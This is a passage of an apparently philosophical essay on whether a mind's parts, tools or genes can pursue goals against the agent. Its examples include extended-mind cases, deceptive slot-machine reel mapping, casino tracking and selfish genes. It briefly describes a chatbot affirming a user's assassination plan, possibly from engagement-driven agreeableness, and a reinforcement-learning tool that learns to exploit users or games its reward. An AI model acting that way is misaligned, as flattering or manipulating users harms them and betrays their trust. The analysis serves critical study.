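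On their view, Otto's notebook is not part of his mind, no matter who wrote in it. But their condition distinguishes cognitive processes from other processes without determining whose they are. The café owner's thoughts also have non-derived content, and they are not Otto's. The things outside Otto's head that are most likely to meet the condition are those that most resemble other agents. The condition also does not exclude a part inside his head that works against him.

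Adams and Maher's own answer bears more directly on whose process it is. They hold that cognition spreads across a coupled system only where the whole system takes responsibility for its semantic activity, which is roughly what it does with meanings. One could argue that this excludes the dieter's app when it orders a pizza she didn't ask for, since she would presumably disown the order. But people also disown things their own brains produce, such as a slip of the tongue or a cruel remark made in anger. If disowning a remark doesn't put its source outside the speaker, disowning the order doesn't show that the app is outside the dieter.

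Embedded cognition is a more cautious alternative to the extended mind, on which Otto's notebook only helps him think. Robert Rupert defends this view in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). In one of his examples, someone wants to talk to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He can find her by looking for whatever is moving, without comparing a detailed picture of the room with a memory of her face. The room makes his task easier, but that doesn't make it part of his mind. Rupert notes that we need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

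Rupert thinks we should prefer the embedded view if it explains people's behaviour as well as the extended view does, because it departs less from what we already believe. This rule seems reasonable, and it would exclude notebooks and apps from the parts that might diverge. The café owner would have changed Otto's surroundings, not his mind. But the rule doesn't exclude the genes, cells and habits inside Otto's skin, so parts could still diverge even if nobody's mind extended beyond the body.

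### The exclusion argument

An argument for excluding a part from an agent would have to appeal to the part's goals if it is to apply both inside and outside the body. Hernández-Orallo and Vold supply its main premise when they distinguish an extended person, *A*[*E*], from a collective of two members, *A* + *E*. In their translation example, someone who hands a novel to a machine translator and collects the result has outsourced the work. Someone who works through a text with the translator, learning where it fails and correcting it, may produce a better translation than either could alone, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold call extension. If she learns the machine's methods and no longer needs it, she has internalised them.

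Since they also make an extender's lack of autonomy crucial, one can build on their distinction an argument that nothing with divergent goals of its own is ever part of an agent:

1. If *E* has goals of its own that diverge from *A*'s, then *E* is autonomous.
2. If *E* is autonomous, then *A* and *E* together are a collective, *A* + *E*, and not an extended agent, *A*[*E*].
3. If they are a collective, then *E* is not part of *A*.
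4. Therefore, if *E* has goals of its own that diverge from *A*'s, *E* is not part of *A*.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but even if they are true, the argument excludes only parts that pursue an aim of their own. It doesn't apply to Otto's notebook, which has no goals and serves the café owner only through what is written in it, or to software whose training left it with a fixed habit of showing pictures of chicken.

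The argument also depends on what "autonomous" means. Hernández-Orallo and Vold use "non-autonomous" for AI systems that help people with tasks rather than perform them alone. But something can have a goal without being able to act alone, so the first premise is false in this sense of "autonomous". For example, the dieter's app might choose each offer by how likely it is to lead to an order, yet achieve nothing unless she taps.

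Suppose instead that a thing is autonomous whenever it adjusts its behaviour to bring about an outcome. The first premise is then true, but the second is hard to believe. The system that keeps a person's body near 37 °C adjusts to heat and cold much as a thermostat does, and it is plainly part of her. The second premise would exclude it even though its goal usually agrees with hers, because that premise excludes all autonomous things, whatever their goals.

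The argument might work better if "autonomous" meant that the whole cannot change a thing's goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* draws this line between sub-entities and ordinary subsystems, and its main example is a delivery company. The company can plan routes and offer bonuses, but it can't directly change what a driver wants. The truck's brakes, by contrast, have a purpose that they did not set and cannot revise.

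The distinction between what an agent can reset and what it has to manage indirectly doesn't match the boundary of the agent either. The dieter cannot reset her appetite, or she would have stopped wanting the chicken dish on the first day of the diet. Her appetite works against her goal, and she has to manage it by keeping certain food out of the house, much as the company manages its drivers with bonuses. Yet nobody concludes that her appetite belongs to someone else. The builder can reset her saw whenever she likes, but most people would say that the saw is not part of her.

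The dieter's app shows that something can be beyond a person's control without being in charge of itself. She may be unable to change what it promotes because only the developer has access to that setting. But the app didn't choose its goal, and couldn't revise it if she gave it good reasons to. To change its behaviour, she would have to bargain with the developer.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes departments, teams and individual employees as sub-entities that together form an organisation, so the driver counts as part of the company even though it cannot set his goals. His goals matter to the company only where they affect deliveries. If he wants to learn the guitar in the evenings, that goal is neither aligned with the company's goals nor opposed to them. The paper also describes a trade-off between keeping sub-entities aligned and leaving them able to deal with the unexpected.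 If the company scripted the driver's every turn, his goals would pose less risk, but he would be less useful when a road was closed. A system can therefore have good reason to contain parts that it cannot reset.

### Conflict inside organisms

Biologists have a similar problem in deciding what counts as one organism rather than a group. David Queller and Joan Strassmann define organisms by high cooperation and low conflict among their parts. A human body fits this definition well because its cells cooperate in almost everything they do, while a flock of gulls fighting over a fish does not. Okasha has a related requirement, unity of purpose, for treating an organism as an agent.

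Having a different goal doesn't necessarily exclude something from being part of an organism. Queller and Strassmann require only that conflict be low, so an organism's parts can conflict to some extent. Unity of purpose is a condition on the whole organism. Okasha's view implies that if too many of an organism's traits served different goals, we should stop treating it as an agent, but its parts would still be its parts. Similarly, people can remain members of a committee even if they disagree so much that it can't act.

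In the exclusion argument, the agent remains intact despite the conflict, and the divergent thing lies outside it. In the biological case, enough conflict would leave no agent at all, and so no goal of the whole for any part to diverge from. This limits how common divergence can be. The dieter's appetite can work against *her* goal only if enough of the rest of her holds together for her to have one. But many parts can still diverge within this limit, particularly if Wilson is right that unity is rarely all or nothing.

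### Definitions and degrees

Someone could rescue the exclusion argument by using "part" only for things whose goals agree with the whole's. That would make its conclusion true by definition, but we would need another word for things that help a system work while having goals that conflict with the system's, and we could ask the same questions about them.

Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on. She navigates the city very well with it and could barely do so without it. Suppose the developer updates the app overnight so that it also tries to get her to stop at a certain chain of petrol stations, and learns which routes work. The next morning she relies on it exactly as before. If the new goal excludes the app from her mind, then the app stopped being part of her mind overnight, even though someone explaining how she finds an address would still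 have to study her and the app together.

A defender of exclusion might reply that when the driver passes a petrol station that isn't on the best route, the app's goals explain this and her own no longer do. This is a good reason to distinguish the app's goals from hers, but we make the same distinction within a person. If she drove to her old workplace on her day off, her habit would explain this better than her goals would, and the habit would still be hers.

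Clark and Chalmers defended their use of "belief" on similar grounds. They claimed that counting the contents of Otto's notebook as beliefs gives a simpler and more useful explanation of what he does, not that it fits standard usage. If we judge "part" in the same way, the taxi driver's app should count as a part when we explain how she navigates, and we should name its separate goal when we explain why she passes the petrol station.

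Another difficulty is that extended belief and conflict both come in degrees. Clark and Chalmers accept that in intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether someone has an extended belief, or that the answer may depend on why we are asking. Similarly, the dieter's app might oppose her one day in a hundred or every day, and an exclusion rule would have to set a limit somewhere in between. But many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, such as the one between day and night.

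Exclusion is harder to defend because integration and conflict can increase together. As the app learns more about the dieter, it can help her plan meals she will actually cook, but it can also learn which evening she is most likely to give in to an offer. She would then be more closely integrated with it by the usual tests, yet the exclusion rule would make it less a part of her. The rule has to let conflict outweigh any amount of integration, and the examples of appetite and habit suggest that we don't ordinarily reason that way.

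### Agents made of agents

Companies, courts and governments seem to show that the parts of an agent can have goals of their own. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that such groups can themselves be agents while their members keep their own goals. A judge may want to go home early, or want a law to fail even though the court upholds it, and still be part of that court.

A weaker form of the exclusion argument survives this example. A defender can accept that the judge is part of the court, since a court is a collective, *A* + *E*, but deny that one judge is part of another. Similarly, the carpenter may be part of a building firm without being part of the builder. Group agents therefore show that some agents have other agents as parts, but they leave open whether an individual person could.

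Clark and Chalmers saw no reason in principle why one person's mental states could not be partly made up of another's, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might hold beliefs for the other, as the notebook does for Otto. A waiter at someone's favourite restaurant might hold her beliefs about which meals she likes, and her accountant or secretary might hold other beliefs.

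Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow something similar, despite what they wrote about autonomy. They mention a parent who extends a child, and stress that they mean how the child operates as an individual, not what the pair can do together. They also say their definition covers AI systems extended by humans. But parents have goals of their own, and so do people who work for an AI system. Either something autonomous can be an extender after all, or these people count as extenders only to the extent that they aren't acting autonomously.

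The last option has some appeal. A waiter has his own life, but when a regular asks what she usually orders, he just tells her. He might count as part of her mind in that role and as an independent agent in every other. But suppose the kitchen has too much fish, so he tells her that she usually orders the fish. He is now pursuing another goal in the same role that made him part of her mind. If she believes him as readily as before, he still meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions of trust, reliance and accessibility.

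Clowes and colleagues point out a problem with counting people as parts of each other's minds. If it is wrong to change the contents of someone's mind without her consent, and her partner's beliefs are among those contents, then he would need her permission to change his own mind. They conclude that a strict right against manipulation cannot apply to socially extended minds without limiting someone else's freedom of thought. This argument concerns what the partner may do, so it doesn't show that he is outside her mind. But it suggests a moral reason for treating people as collaborators, whatever the tests for cognition imply.

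### Parts of a process and parts of an agent

Telakivi and colleagues offer a way to keep something of both views, arguing that whether a device is part of a person's cognitive process is a separate question from whether it is part of the *agent*. They focus on moral agents, who must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and act on the results. Their six cases use hypothetical devices, though much of the necessary technology exists.

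| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, whose severe personality disorder impairs her self-control | A shirt that improves impulse control | She can choose freely |
| Riku, who can't recognise other people's emotions | A helmet that detects them from faces, movements and voices | He can take them into account |
| Lisa, whose depression keeps her from acting | A pump that times and boosts her motivation | She can do what she decides to do |
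| Reko, who is overloaded with daily tasks | An assistant that plans his day and drafts his messages | He loses control of his choices |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes supplies false memories | He reasons from false beliefs |
| Sari, who is tired of the effort of being good | A device that prompts her to do the right thing | She loses the motivation to do it |

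Telakivi and colleagues find that we respond to these cases differently. We readily say that Mari and her shirt together make up a moral agent, though Mari without it would not be one in this area of her life. But we don't say that Reko and his assistant make up a defective agent. It seems more natural to say that Reko is a moral agent and the assistant is getting in his way. This is odd, because in each case a device has taken over some of the person's thinking.

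They suggest that the difference may be justified in terms of agency. If certain abilities make someone a moral agent, then whatever provides those abilities is part of the agent, and whatever suppresses them is not. The shirt would then count as part of the agent but the assistant would not, even if both played the same sort of role in a cognitive process. They also consider the philosopher Michael Wheeler's proposal to treat cognition as embedded rather than extended in some risky cases involving AI, which would make the assistant only an outside influence on Reko.

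Separating the process from the agent is a useful concession for the exclusion argument, because a device with its own goals can then be part of how someone thinks and is excluded only from being part of who is acting. But the cases don't support treating divergent goals as the reason to exclude a device. Jari's enhancer misfires, as a faulty memory might, and nothing in the story suggests that its misfires promote any particular outcome. Sari's device promotes exactly what she bought it to promote, and the harm is that she stops caring about that goal herself. Only Reko's assistant comes close to having goals that differ from his, and even it seems to be overdoing the job he gave it.

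A small change to the helpful cases can make a device's goals diverge from its user's. Suppose that Riku's helmet reads emotions accurately but also learns to make him linger with people wearing its maker's other products. It still lets him notice when he has upset someone, the ability that made the original helmet part of the moral agent on Telakivi and colleagues' suggestion. So it should still belong to the agent, although it now has a goal he doesn't share, because their standard is whether a device supports the abilities needed for agency, and a device can do this while serving someone else.

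Treating a device as a case of embedded cognition whenever it causes harm is also a problem because harm can take time to appear. Reko's assistant works well at first. If it was part of him in the first month and an outside influence in the third, something other than its connection to him must have changed its status. If it was outside him all along, then Mari's shirt may be outside her too, since it could also begin to cause harm. Telakivi and colleagues doubt that even Mari, Riku and Lisa fully control their devices.

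### What the classification changes

Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes and colleagues for the view that the largest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same however we classify a device. But Clowes and colleagues themselves think only that some concerns stay the same, and that the classification has important consequences for other concerns.

Responsibility is their main example of a concern that changes. A recruiter called Janet relies on an AI system to assess job applicants, and it turns out to favour some because of their gender or ethnicity. If the system is only a tool, the blame seems to fall mostly on its developer, because Janet couldn't see how the software worked. If it is part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and we usually hold people responsible for what they decide. Hernández-Orallo and Vold had already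 warned that treating users' minds as extended could dilute the developer's responsibility.

Clowes and colleagues compare Janet with Anna, an architect who has mastered her design software. We credit Anna for her buildings, not the company that wrote the software. If we then excuse Janet because her system wasn't really part of her, we seem to be drawing the mind's boundary according to whether we like the result. The cases may also differ in how much control each woman has, since Anna controls how her software contributes to a design, while Janet may only see a ranking. If so, the degree of control explains who deserves credit or blame, and we could judge it without first deciding where either woman's mind ends.

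The classification also affects what counts as an injury. Clowes and colleagues report a suggestion by Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos that destroying a smartphone that has become part of someone's mind could be as wrong as a neurological assault. Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, we should compare modifying an AI extender to modifying the brain, so a manufacturer would need informed consent for every update. Defenders of embedded cognition reply that property law already protects people's phones. But ordinary property law might treat the phone's owner much like the owner of a broken camera, and Otto would lose far more than the camera's owner if someone burned his notebook.

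These protections could make a part's divergent goals harder to remove. If the dieter's app is part of her mind, she has a strong claim against anyone who alters it without her consent, including a takeaway chain that wants to make it more persuasive. But this would also stop the developer from removing the chain's influence without asking her, even though she would probably welcome that as much as the basketball fan would welcome a corrected fact. A right to control changes to her own mind is most useful if she knows what the app is doing.

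Other concerns stay much the same. If a company can read everything Otto has stored online, he has a complaint about privacy whether the company has read his mind or only his records. Clowes and colleagues add that special protection for extended minds could reduce privacy. To know which files count as part of someone's mind, a company would have to watch that person more closely to find out how often they use the files and how much they trust them.

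Whether a component diverges also doesn't depend on whether it counts as part of the agent. Janet's employer could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and see whether the system ranks them differently. The result would be the same whether the system is part of Janet or a tool on her desk.

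## Tools and external memories that serve someone else

Timms and Spurrett also leave open where a person's mind ends. They distinguish hostile scaffolding, which harms its user and benefits someone else, from *benign* scaffolding, which serves the person doing the task. For example, a jacket hung on the bathroom door is benign scaffolding when it reminds someone to dress smartly in the morning.

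### What makes scaffolding hostile

The same structure can be benign for one task and hostile for another. In a 2022 master's dissertation, Timms discusses casino floors laid out as mazes, with short, narrow aisles that lead visitors to slot machines. This layout helps a visitor who has come to gamble find a machine sooner. But the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll, whose research Timms draws on, described Todd, a member of Gamblers Anonymous who was crossing a casino to meet friends at a restaurant. He felt lost and struggled to look away from the machines, although he didn't play. If he had, the layout would have defeated his purpose and earned the casino money. Paramedics called to heart attacks also get lost on casino floors, but the maze isn't hostile to their task because the casino gains nothing from their delay.

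For a structure such as a tool to count as hostile, Timms and Spurrett require its beneficiary to be "in the loop", meaning that the beneficiary influences where the structure is or what its important features are. They imagine a worker so captivated by a time-management tool that she neglects the work she meant to organise, and loses out to a competitor. The competitor benefits but had nothing to do with the tool, so the tool isn't hostile. It would be hostile if the competitor had recommended it in the hope of wasting her time, and it did.

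Timms adds that this influence need not be deliberate. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. The females presumably don't plan this, but the meals help explain why the imitation evolved.

Scaffolding also varies by degree in how much of a task it takes over. The jacket is only a cue, so Timms and Spurrett call it *shallow*. A month planner is *deep* because it does some of the work of scheduling. Its owner can find two free weekdays in a row by looking for two empty squares side by side. If she kept the same engagements on scraps of paper in a bag marked "April", she would have to read and sort them all.

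Shallow hostile scaffolding already has familiar names, such as mimicry and camouflage. Deep hostile scaffolding would be more surprising, because someone else would have arranged a stage of a person's own reasoning to give the wrong result.

### Cuckoos and sea charts

Timms and Spurrett base part of their argument on Richard Dawkins's *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype consists of the effects its genes have on its body and behaviour. Dawkins argued that these effects can extend beyond the organism's body, so a beaver's dam is as much a part of its phenotype as its teeth are. They can even extend to another animal's behaviour. When reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick in their nest, they help spread the cuckoo's genes instead of their own.

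Clark has often compared the extended mind to one of Dawkins's examples, the spider's web, which helps the spider that built it. But Spurrett points out in *The Extended Cuckoo* that cuckoos, which are parasites, appear on more than five times as many pages of Dawkins's book as webs do. He thinks defenders of extended minds have borrowed the part of Dawkins's argument about structures that help their builders and left out the part about parasites.

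Dawkins considered whether a parasite could control its host's behaviour through the host's senses or by acting directly on its nervous system, as a drug does. Cuckoos act through the host's senses. In Spain, where cuckoo chicks have orange mouths, rufous bush chats bring more food to their own chicks if an experimenter has dyed the chicks' mouths orange. Reed warblers in England don't respond to the dye, but they bring more food when they hear recordings of a cuckoo chick begging.

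Spurrett suggests another way, which works only on a host that does some of its thinking outside its head. He imagines reed warblers that put a marker in the nest after every feeding trip, stop collecting food when there are three markers, and clear them out the next morning. Cuckoo chicks already push eggs and other chicks out of the nest, so a chick might also push out a marker whenever there was more than one. The number of markers would then never reach three, and the warblers would never get their signal to stop.

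The warblers in this story see the markers correctly and follow their rule correctly. They could protect themselves by also keeping count in their heads, but then the markers would save them little effort. The markers are useful because the birds rely on them without checking, which also lets the chick exploit them.

Some real spiders may do something similar. A web carries information about the direction, distance and size of whatever is moving on it, and its owner can tune it by tightening threads. Certain jumping spiders hunt other spiders by making vibrations in their webs, which draw smaller spiders into a full attack but bring larger ones to investigate without attacking. The hunter is interfering with its prey's information processing if the web is part of that processing, but this is ordinary mimicry if the web only carries signals to the prey's senses. Timms and Spurrett admit that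 they have no plausible example of deep hostile scaffolding in other animals, and the spiders are at best a borderline case.

Examples involving people are easier to imagine, because people rely on many more tools. Spurrett describes a community that lives by raiding ships that run aground on its shore. The community supplies ships with charts that are accurate for most purposes but show clear water along certain courses near its rocks. Navigators draw a straight line on a chart instead of doing difficult calculations, and with these charts the method works on almost every voyage.

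The plan depends on the accurate parts of such a chart, because navigators would soon stop using one that was wrong everywhere. As with the dieter's app, a user can come to trust a tool that helps her most of the time, and so rely on it on the few occasions when it works against her for someone else's benefit. The navigator is worse off than the dieter, though, because he may die the first time the chart misleads him, with no chance to learn from it.

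### The odds on a slot machine

Timms and Spurrett's main real-world example is the slot machine. Many people gamble for entertainment and may not expect to win money overall, so Timms and Spurrett consider the narrower task of deciding whether to keep playing. Even someone happy to pay for an evening's fun has to decide when she has had enough, and the casino stops earning from her when she quits.

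Early slot machines gave players some help with this decision. The Liberty Bell of 1899 had three spinning reels and paid ten nickels if all three stopped on a bell. Because the reels themselves determined the result, someone who watched them long enough could estimate her chances, and a reel that stopped one place from a bell really had come close.

On a modern gambling machine, a computer determines the result before the reels display it. The Australian Institute of Family Studies explains in *How electronic gambling machines work* that when a player presses the button, the computer takes the latest numbers from a random number generator and converts them into positions on a list of symbols.

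This allows a designer to change the odds without changing the reels. The standard method, now called *virtual reel mapping*, comes from a patent by Telnaes (1984), *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*. For each reel, the computer picks a number from a range larger than the number of places where the reel can stop, such as 1 to 64 for a reel with 22 stops. It then halts the reel at the stop assigned to that number in a table. The designer can assign many numbers to a blank and only one to the jackpot symbol.

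Suppose that each of three reels has 22 stops, and that one stop on each reel is the jackpot symbol. If every stop were equally likely, the chance of three jackpot symbols would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{22}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{10{,}648}$$

If the computer instead picks from 64 numbers for each reel, and only one of them leads to the jackpot symbol, the chance is

$$\left(\frac{1}{64}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{262{,}144}$$

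The true chance of a jackpot is about 25 times lower than it appears from the reels. Someone making ten plays a minute would hit one about every 437 hours on average, rather than every 18 hours as they would with the apparent odds.

Telnaes could have lengthened the odds honestly by using larger reels, but he noted that players think less of such machines. He wanted a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has". As Timms and Spurrett argue, players were using the reels to judge probability, and the designers let them keep doing so while making their judgements wrong.

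Defenders of virtual reels said that longer odds let casinos offer larger jackpots. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, doubts that this explains every game. He collected the odds for seven games, including one with a jackpot chance of 1 in 262,144. The four with published jackpots all paid 1,000 credits or less on a one-coin bet. A machine with ordinary 22-stop reels could easily pay that much.

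The distortion can affect the smaller prizes as well. In *Slot machine structural characteristics*, Harrigan worked through a sample game with 64 numbers mapped to the 22 stops on each reel. If the stops had been equally likely, a player betting one coin at a time would have got back 184.5% of her bets on average. The true figure was 85.6%. The gap measures how misleading the display is, but it doesn't measure how wrong players' beliefs are, because few players would work out such a percentage from the reels.

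### Near misses

The table that assigns numbers to stops also determines how often a player seems to have nearly won. The machine's window shows the stops just above and below the *payline*, the line where winning symbols must land. If the computer selects a blank next to the jackpot symbol, the player sees the jackpot symbol just off the payline. Designers can make this happen more often by assigning extra numbers to the neighbouring blanks, a technique called *clustering*. Harrigan describes a reel on which the top symbol had one number and the blanks on either side had five each. On average, for each time the symbol landed on the payline, it appeared five times just above the line and five times just below.

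The effect is easy to calculate for the machine with one jackpot symbol on each reel. In the last column, a near miss is any spin in which two jackpot symbols land on the payline and the third stops just above or below it.

| Design of each reel | Jackpot symbol on payline | Jackpot symbol just above or below | Near misses per jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 equally likely stops | 4.5% | 9.1% | 6 |
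| 64 numbers, 1 for each neighbouring blank | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6 |
| 64 numbers, 3 for each neighbouring blank | 1.6% | 9.4% | 18 |
| 64 numbers, 5 for each neighbouring blank | 1.6% | 15.6% | 30 |

A player who had learned from honest reels to expect one jackpot for every six near misses would overestimate her chances fivefold on the last machine.

Timms and Spurrett call frequent near misses an inevitable by-product of virtual reel mapping. Harrigan considers this a common misunderstanding, because regulators could require designers to assign only one number to each blank beside a paying symbol, as in the second row. The calculation supports him, but it also suggests why people make the mistake. A designer who spread the other 63 numbers evenly over the remaining 21 stops would get three times as many near misses per jackpot as on honest reels (third row), without trying to produce any. Clustering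 produces even more near misses, and designers do it by choice.

Harrigan's account of Nevada's public hearings shows that manufacturers knew about the problem from the start. In 1983, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT told regulators that showing extra jackpot symbols beside the payline would be false advertising, but that his company would want to do it if they allowed it. The president of the Nevada distributor for Bally, another manufacturer, wrote that virtual reels would visually mislead players. He asked an official to add that Bally would design such machines if regulators approved them and the market demanded them. The regulators approved virtual reels unanimously.

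Nevada later banned another way of producing near misses. Machines made by the company Universal first determined that a play had lost and then chose which losing combination to display, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline itself. After hearings in 1988 and 1989, regulators made Universal refit its machines, but the new rules did not mention clustering.

Manufacturers also tried to preserve the feeling of working a real mechanism. Some built handles that felt as though they were loading springs. Others let players stop the reels themselves, though this had no effect on the result. According to Schüll, whom Timms and Spurrett quote, players who could stop the reels seemed to feel that they influenced the outcome, and kept playing for significantly longer.

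How much near misses prolong play is less clear. Timms and Spurrett cite several studies in which near misses prolonged play, but note that not everyone accepts the effect. They also point out that gambling addiction develops much faster with machines than with other forms of gambling. This is a serious reason to think that machines harm some players, but we can't tell from it how much of the harm comes from misleading odds and how much from fast, continuous play.

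### The pain point

Virtual reel mapping shows every player the same distorted odds, but casinos also began adjusting to individuals. In 1985 they introduced punch cards modelled on airline and bank loyalty schemes. Staff notched a player's card when she won a jackpot, and she could exchange enough notches for a reward. Casinos now record every bet, how fast a player presses the buttons, when she takes breaks, and what she eats and drinks.

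In 2005, the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would use such records to estimate how much each player could lose before she stopped. Shortly before a player reached this *pain point*, the casino would send over an employee called a Luck Ambassador with a voucher for a meal, a show or more gambling.

The system backfired because players, especially the most valuable ones, disliked the interruptions. Schüll added in a Christian Science Monitor interview, *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*, that they didn't want to visit a kiosk either. Timms cites a consultant who said that one woman put five dollars of her own into the machine so that the staff would go away and let her play.

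Casinos then moved the offers onto the machines, where a player could receive credits at her pain point without looking up. She could play with these credits but not exchange them for cash. Timms considers this version more successful, though he doesn't give figures for how much longer people played. If he is right, the offers worked better once they were part of the game that absorbed the player. A Luck Ambassador's arrival may have reminded her that she could stop.

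Timms and Spurrett count player tracking as deep hostile scaffolding because the casino processes so much information about the player's state of mind. Timms compares it to a smartwatch that estimates its wearer's stress. But the watch does some of the wearer's self-monitoring for her and shows her the result. The casino makes its estimate for its own purposes, and the player receives only credits. The on-screen offers clearly change her decision about whether to stop, but it is less clear that the system does any of her thinking for her. The reels are a better example of deep scaffolding because players use them to judge their chances.

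### Sterelny's objection

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, from whom Timms and Spurrett take the term "hostile", doubts that people will often corrupt shared resources. He accepts that someone might alter Otto's notebook, but thinks the danger is mostly limited to high-stakes dealings between individuals. Someone who wanted to misdirect one passenger with a false underground map would have to replace the maps in stations, carriages and print, which would rarely be worth the effort.

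Even if misleading people were easy, it might not benefit anyone. Sterelny mentions the Monty Python sketch about a Hungarian phrasebook that makes its users say absurd things in English. He suggests the sketch is funny partly because it is hard to see what the phrasebook's author could gain without knowing who will use the book, where, or with what result.

Spurrett replies that these protections are real but don't always apply. A ship may carry only one chart, so the raiders don't have to replace dozens of copies. A casino controls the whole building and can profit from anyone who comes in, so it doesn't need to target a particular victim. Timms and Spurrett add that the casino, unlike the author of the phrasebook, can see what its customers do and respond. Companies whose apps people carry on their phones can do the same.

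The history of slot machines also suggests that sharing can make corruption more profitable. Harrigan quotes a gaming laboratory executive who wrote in 1997 that more than 80% of spinning-reel machines used Telnaes's method. A suspicious player who switched machines would probably have found the same kind of distortion. Having many copies protects people only if some of them are reliable.

It also helps if people can tell when a resource has misled them. A passenger with a false map knows it when she ends up at the wrong station, but a slot machine player expects to lose most of the time, so losing is little evidence about whether the odds are what they seem. Even if the odds of a jackpot were honestly 1 in 10,648, she would have about a 37% chance of not winning one in 10,648 plays. That chance would fall below 5% only after nearly 32,000 plays, or more than 53 hours at ten plays a minute.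 Smaller prizes would give her evidence sooner, but only if she kept careful records.

Spurrett therefore predicts that a method of manipulation will probably occur if its producer can discover it and would gain more from it than it costs. This is hard to test without an independent estimate of the costs, since one can always explain a missing example by saying that the costs were too high. But the prediction does imply that a defence has to make manipulation less profitable. Regulation can do this by making manipulation more expensive, and education by making it less effective. Spurrett worries that companies can adapt faster than either, because they can test new versions of a product on some users while still earning money from the rest. Regulation can also be incomplete, as when the Nevada rules removed one method of producing near misses but left a cheaper one in place.

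### Harm without an exploiter

AI tools can also mislead people without anyone intending to profit. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that when people regularly use a chatbot to remember and plan, its errors can become part of their thinking. She gives the example of lawyers who used a chatbot to format citations, which introduced mistakes into a court document. This was a malfunction rather than hostile scaffolding, because the mistakes embarrassed the lawyers and benefited nobody.

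Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 spent weeks telling a chatbot companion about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot told him that he was well trained and that the plan was viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler thinks chatbots are unusual because they can store someone's thoughts, as a notebook does, and also respond to them as another person would.

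It's hard to see who could have gained from Chail's plot, but a company might gain from a chatbot that agrees with its users if agreement keeps them talking. If the developer kept the chatbot agreeable for that reason, the developer's interests would help explain why it agreed with Chail, even if the developer was horrified by what happened. Chail's case doesn't establish any such motive. To find one, an investigator would need to know whether the time users spent talking affected which version of the chatbot the developer chose.

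Spurrett gives an example with a clearer commercial interest. Mark Alfano and colleagues found evidence that YouTube's recommendations amplify extremist content and conspiracy theories. Google, which owns YouTube, gains nothing from the success of extremist groups, but it earns more from advertising when people watch long series of videos. Amplifying extremism would then be a side effect of promoting whatever kept people watching.

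A tool can also change what its user wants. Timms discusses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's argument that Twitter (now X) turns conversation into a game by scoring posts with likes and retweets. Someone may join to understand other people, see that angry posts score well, and gradually come to care more about the score. Timms considers this hostile because the platform profits from the extra activity. But once the user wants a high score, the platform helps her get one, so comparing what it promotes with her current goals would show no divergence. To detect the divergence, one would have to use the goals she had when she joined, or argue that the change was bad for her.

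### Whether the tool has a goal

A slot machine's table of numbers has no goal of its own. It only serves the casino's and the manufacturer's goal of keeping people at the machine, much as Otto's notebook serves the café owner's. If players stopped caring about near misses, the table would go on producing them until someone replaced it. The manufacturers, by contrast, were ready to change their designs to fit what regulators allowed and the market demanded.

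Player tracking is harder to classify. A system that offers credits whenever someone nears her pain point adjusts its behaviour to circumstances, but it may be no more sophisticated than the miswired thermostat. If the credits started to annoy people and made them leave sooner, a system with a fixed rule would keep offering them. When something like this happened with the Luck Ambassadors, it was people at the casinos who noticed and changed the method.

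By contrast, a system that learned from the results of its own offers would try something else if credits stopped working, perhaps a free drink or a faster game. Spurrett warns of tools that use reinforcement learning to discover how to exploit people while those people are using them. Such a tool would have the goal of prolonging play, at least in the thin sense, even though the casino chose that goal.

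The tool could then work against the casino as well as its customers. If its designers had rewarded it only for the time customers spent at the machine, it might learn to hand out so many free credits that people played all night at the casino's expense.

Spurrett suggests that one of a person's own subsystems could also manipulate her, if that subsystem is enough like an agent and responds to its own local rewards. He compares this to the way a gene's interests can differ from those of the organism that carries it.

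## Genes and cells that gain at the organism's expense

Divergence from the whole is easiest to measure in genes, because biologists can count both the copies a gene leaves and the offspring its carriers lose. A gene's interest is what natural selection favours, which is leaving more copies of itself, but the gene doesn't represent this or any other aim. Spurrett notes that this interest often coincides with the organism's interest in reproducing. For example, a gene that helps a mouse raise more pups will normally end up in more mice.

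Selfish genetic elements are stretches of DNA that can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if the organism gains nothing or suffers (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). The word "selfish" describes only their effects.

### Biased transmission

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass one to each offspring. An animal with a single copy of a variant normally passes it to about half of its offspring. A *driving* gene reaches a larger share, *k*, often by disabling the sperm that lack it.

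Suppose that carriers with one copy leave fewer offspring than other animals by a fraction *s*. In a population of constant size, an average animal leaves two offspring that survive to breed, so a fair and harmless gene leaves one copy of itself for each copy in the previous generation. A driving gene leaves 2*k*(1 − *s*). While the gene is rare, almost all its carriers have only one copy, so it spreads if

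$$2k(1-s) > 1$$

For a fair gene, *k* is one half, and the condition holds only if *s* is negative, meaning that carriers leave more offspring than other animals. Apart from chance, a fair gene can therefore spread only by helping its carriers reproduce. A gene with *k* = 0.9 can spread as long as *s* is below 1 − 1/1.8, which means its carriers can leave up to about 44% fewer offspring than other animals.

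Many driving genes do most of their harm to animals that inherit two copies. In a simple model, carriers with one copy lose nothing and offspring with two copies die. Assume also that the population is large, that animals mate at random, and that the gene drives in both sexes. If the gene's frequency in eggs and sperm is *q*, then a fraction *q*² of fertilised eggs have two copies and die, while 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one copy and survive. The next generation of eggs and sperm has the frequency

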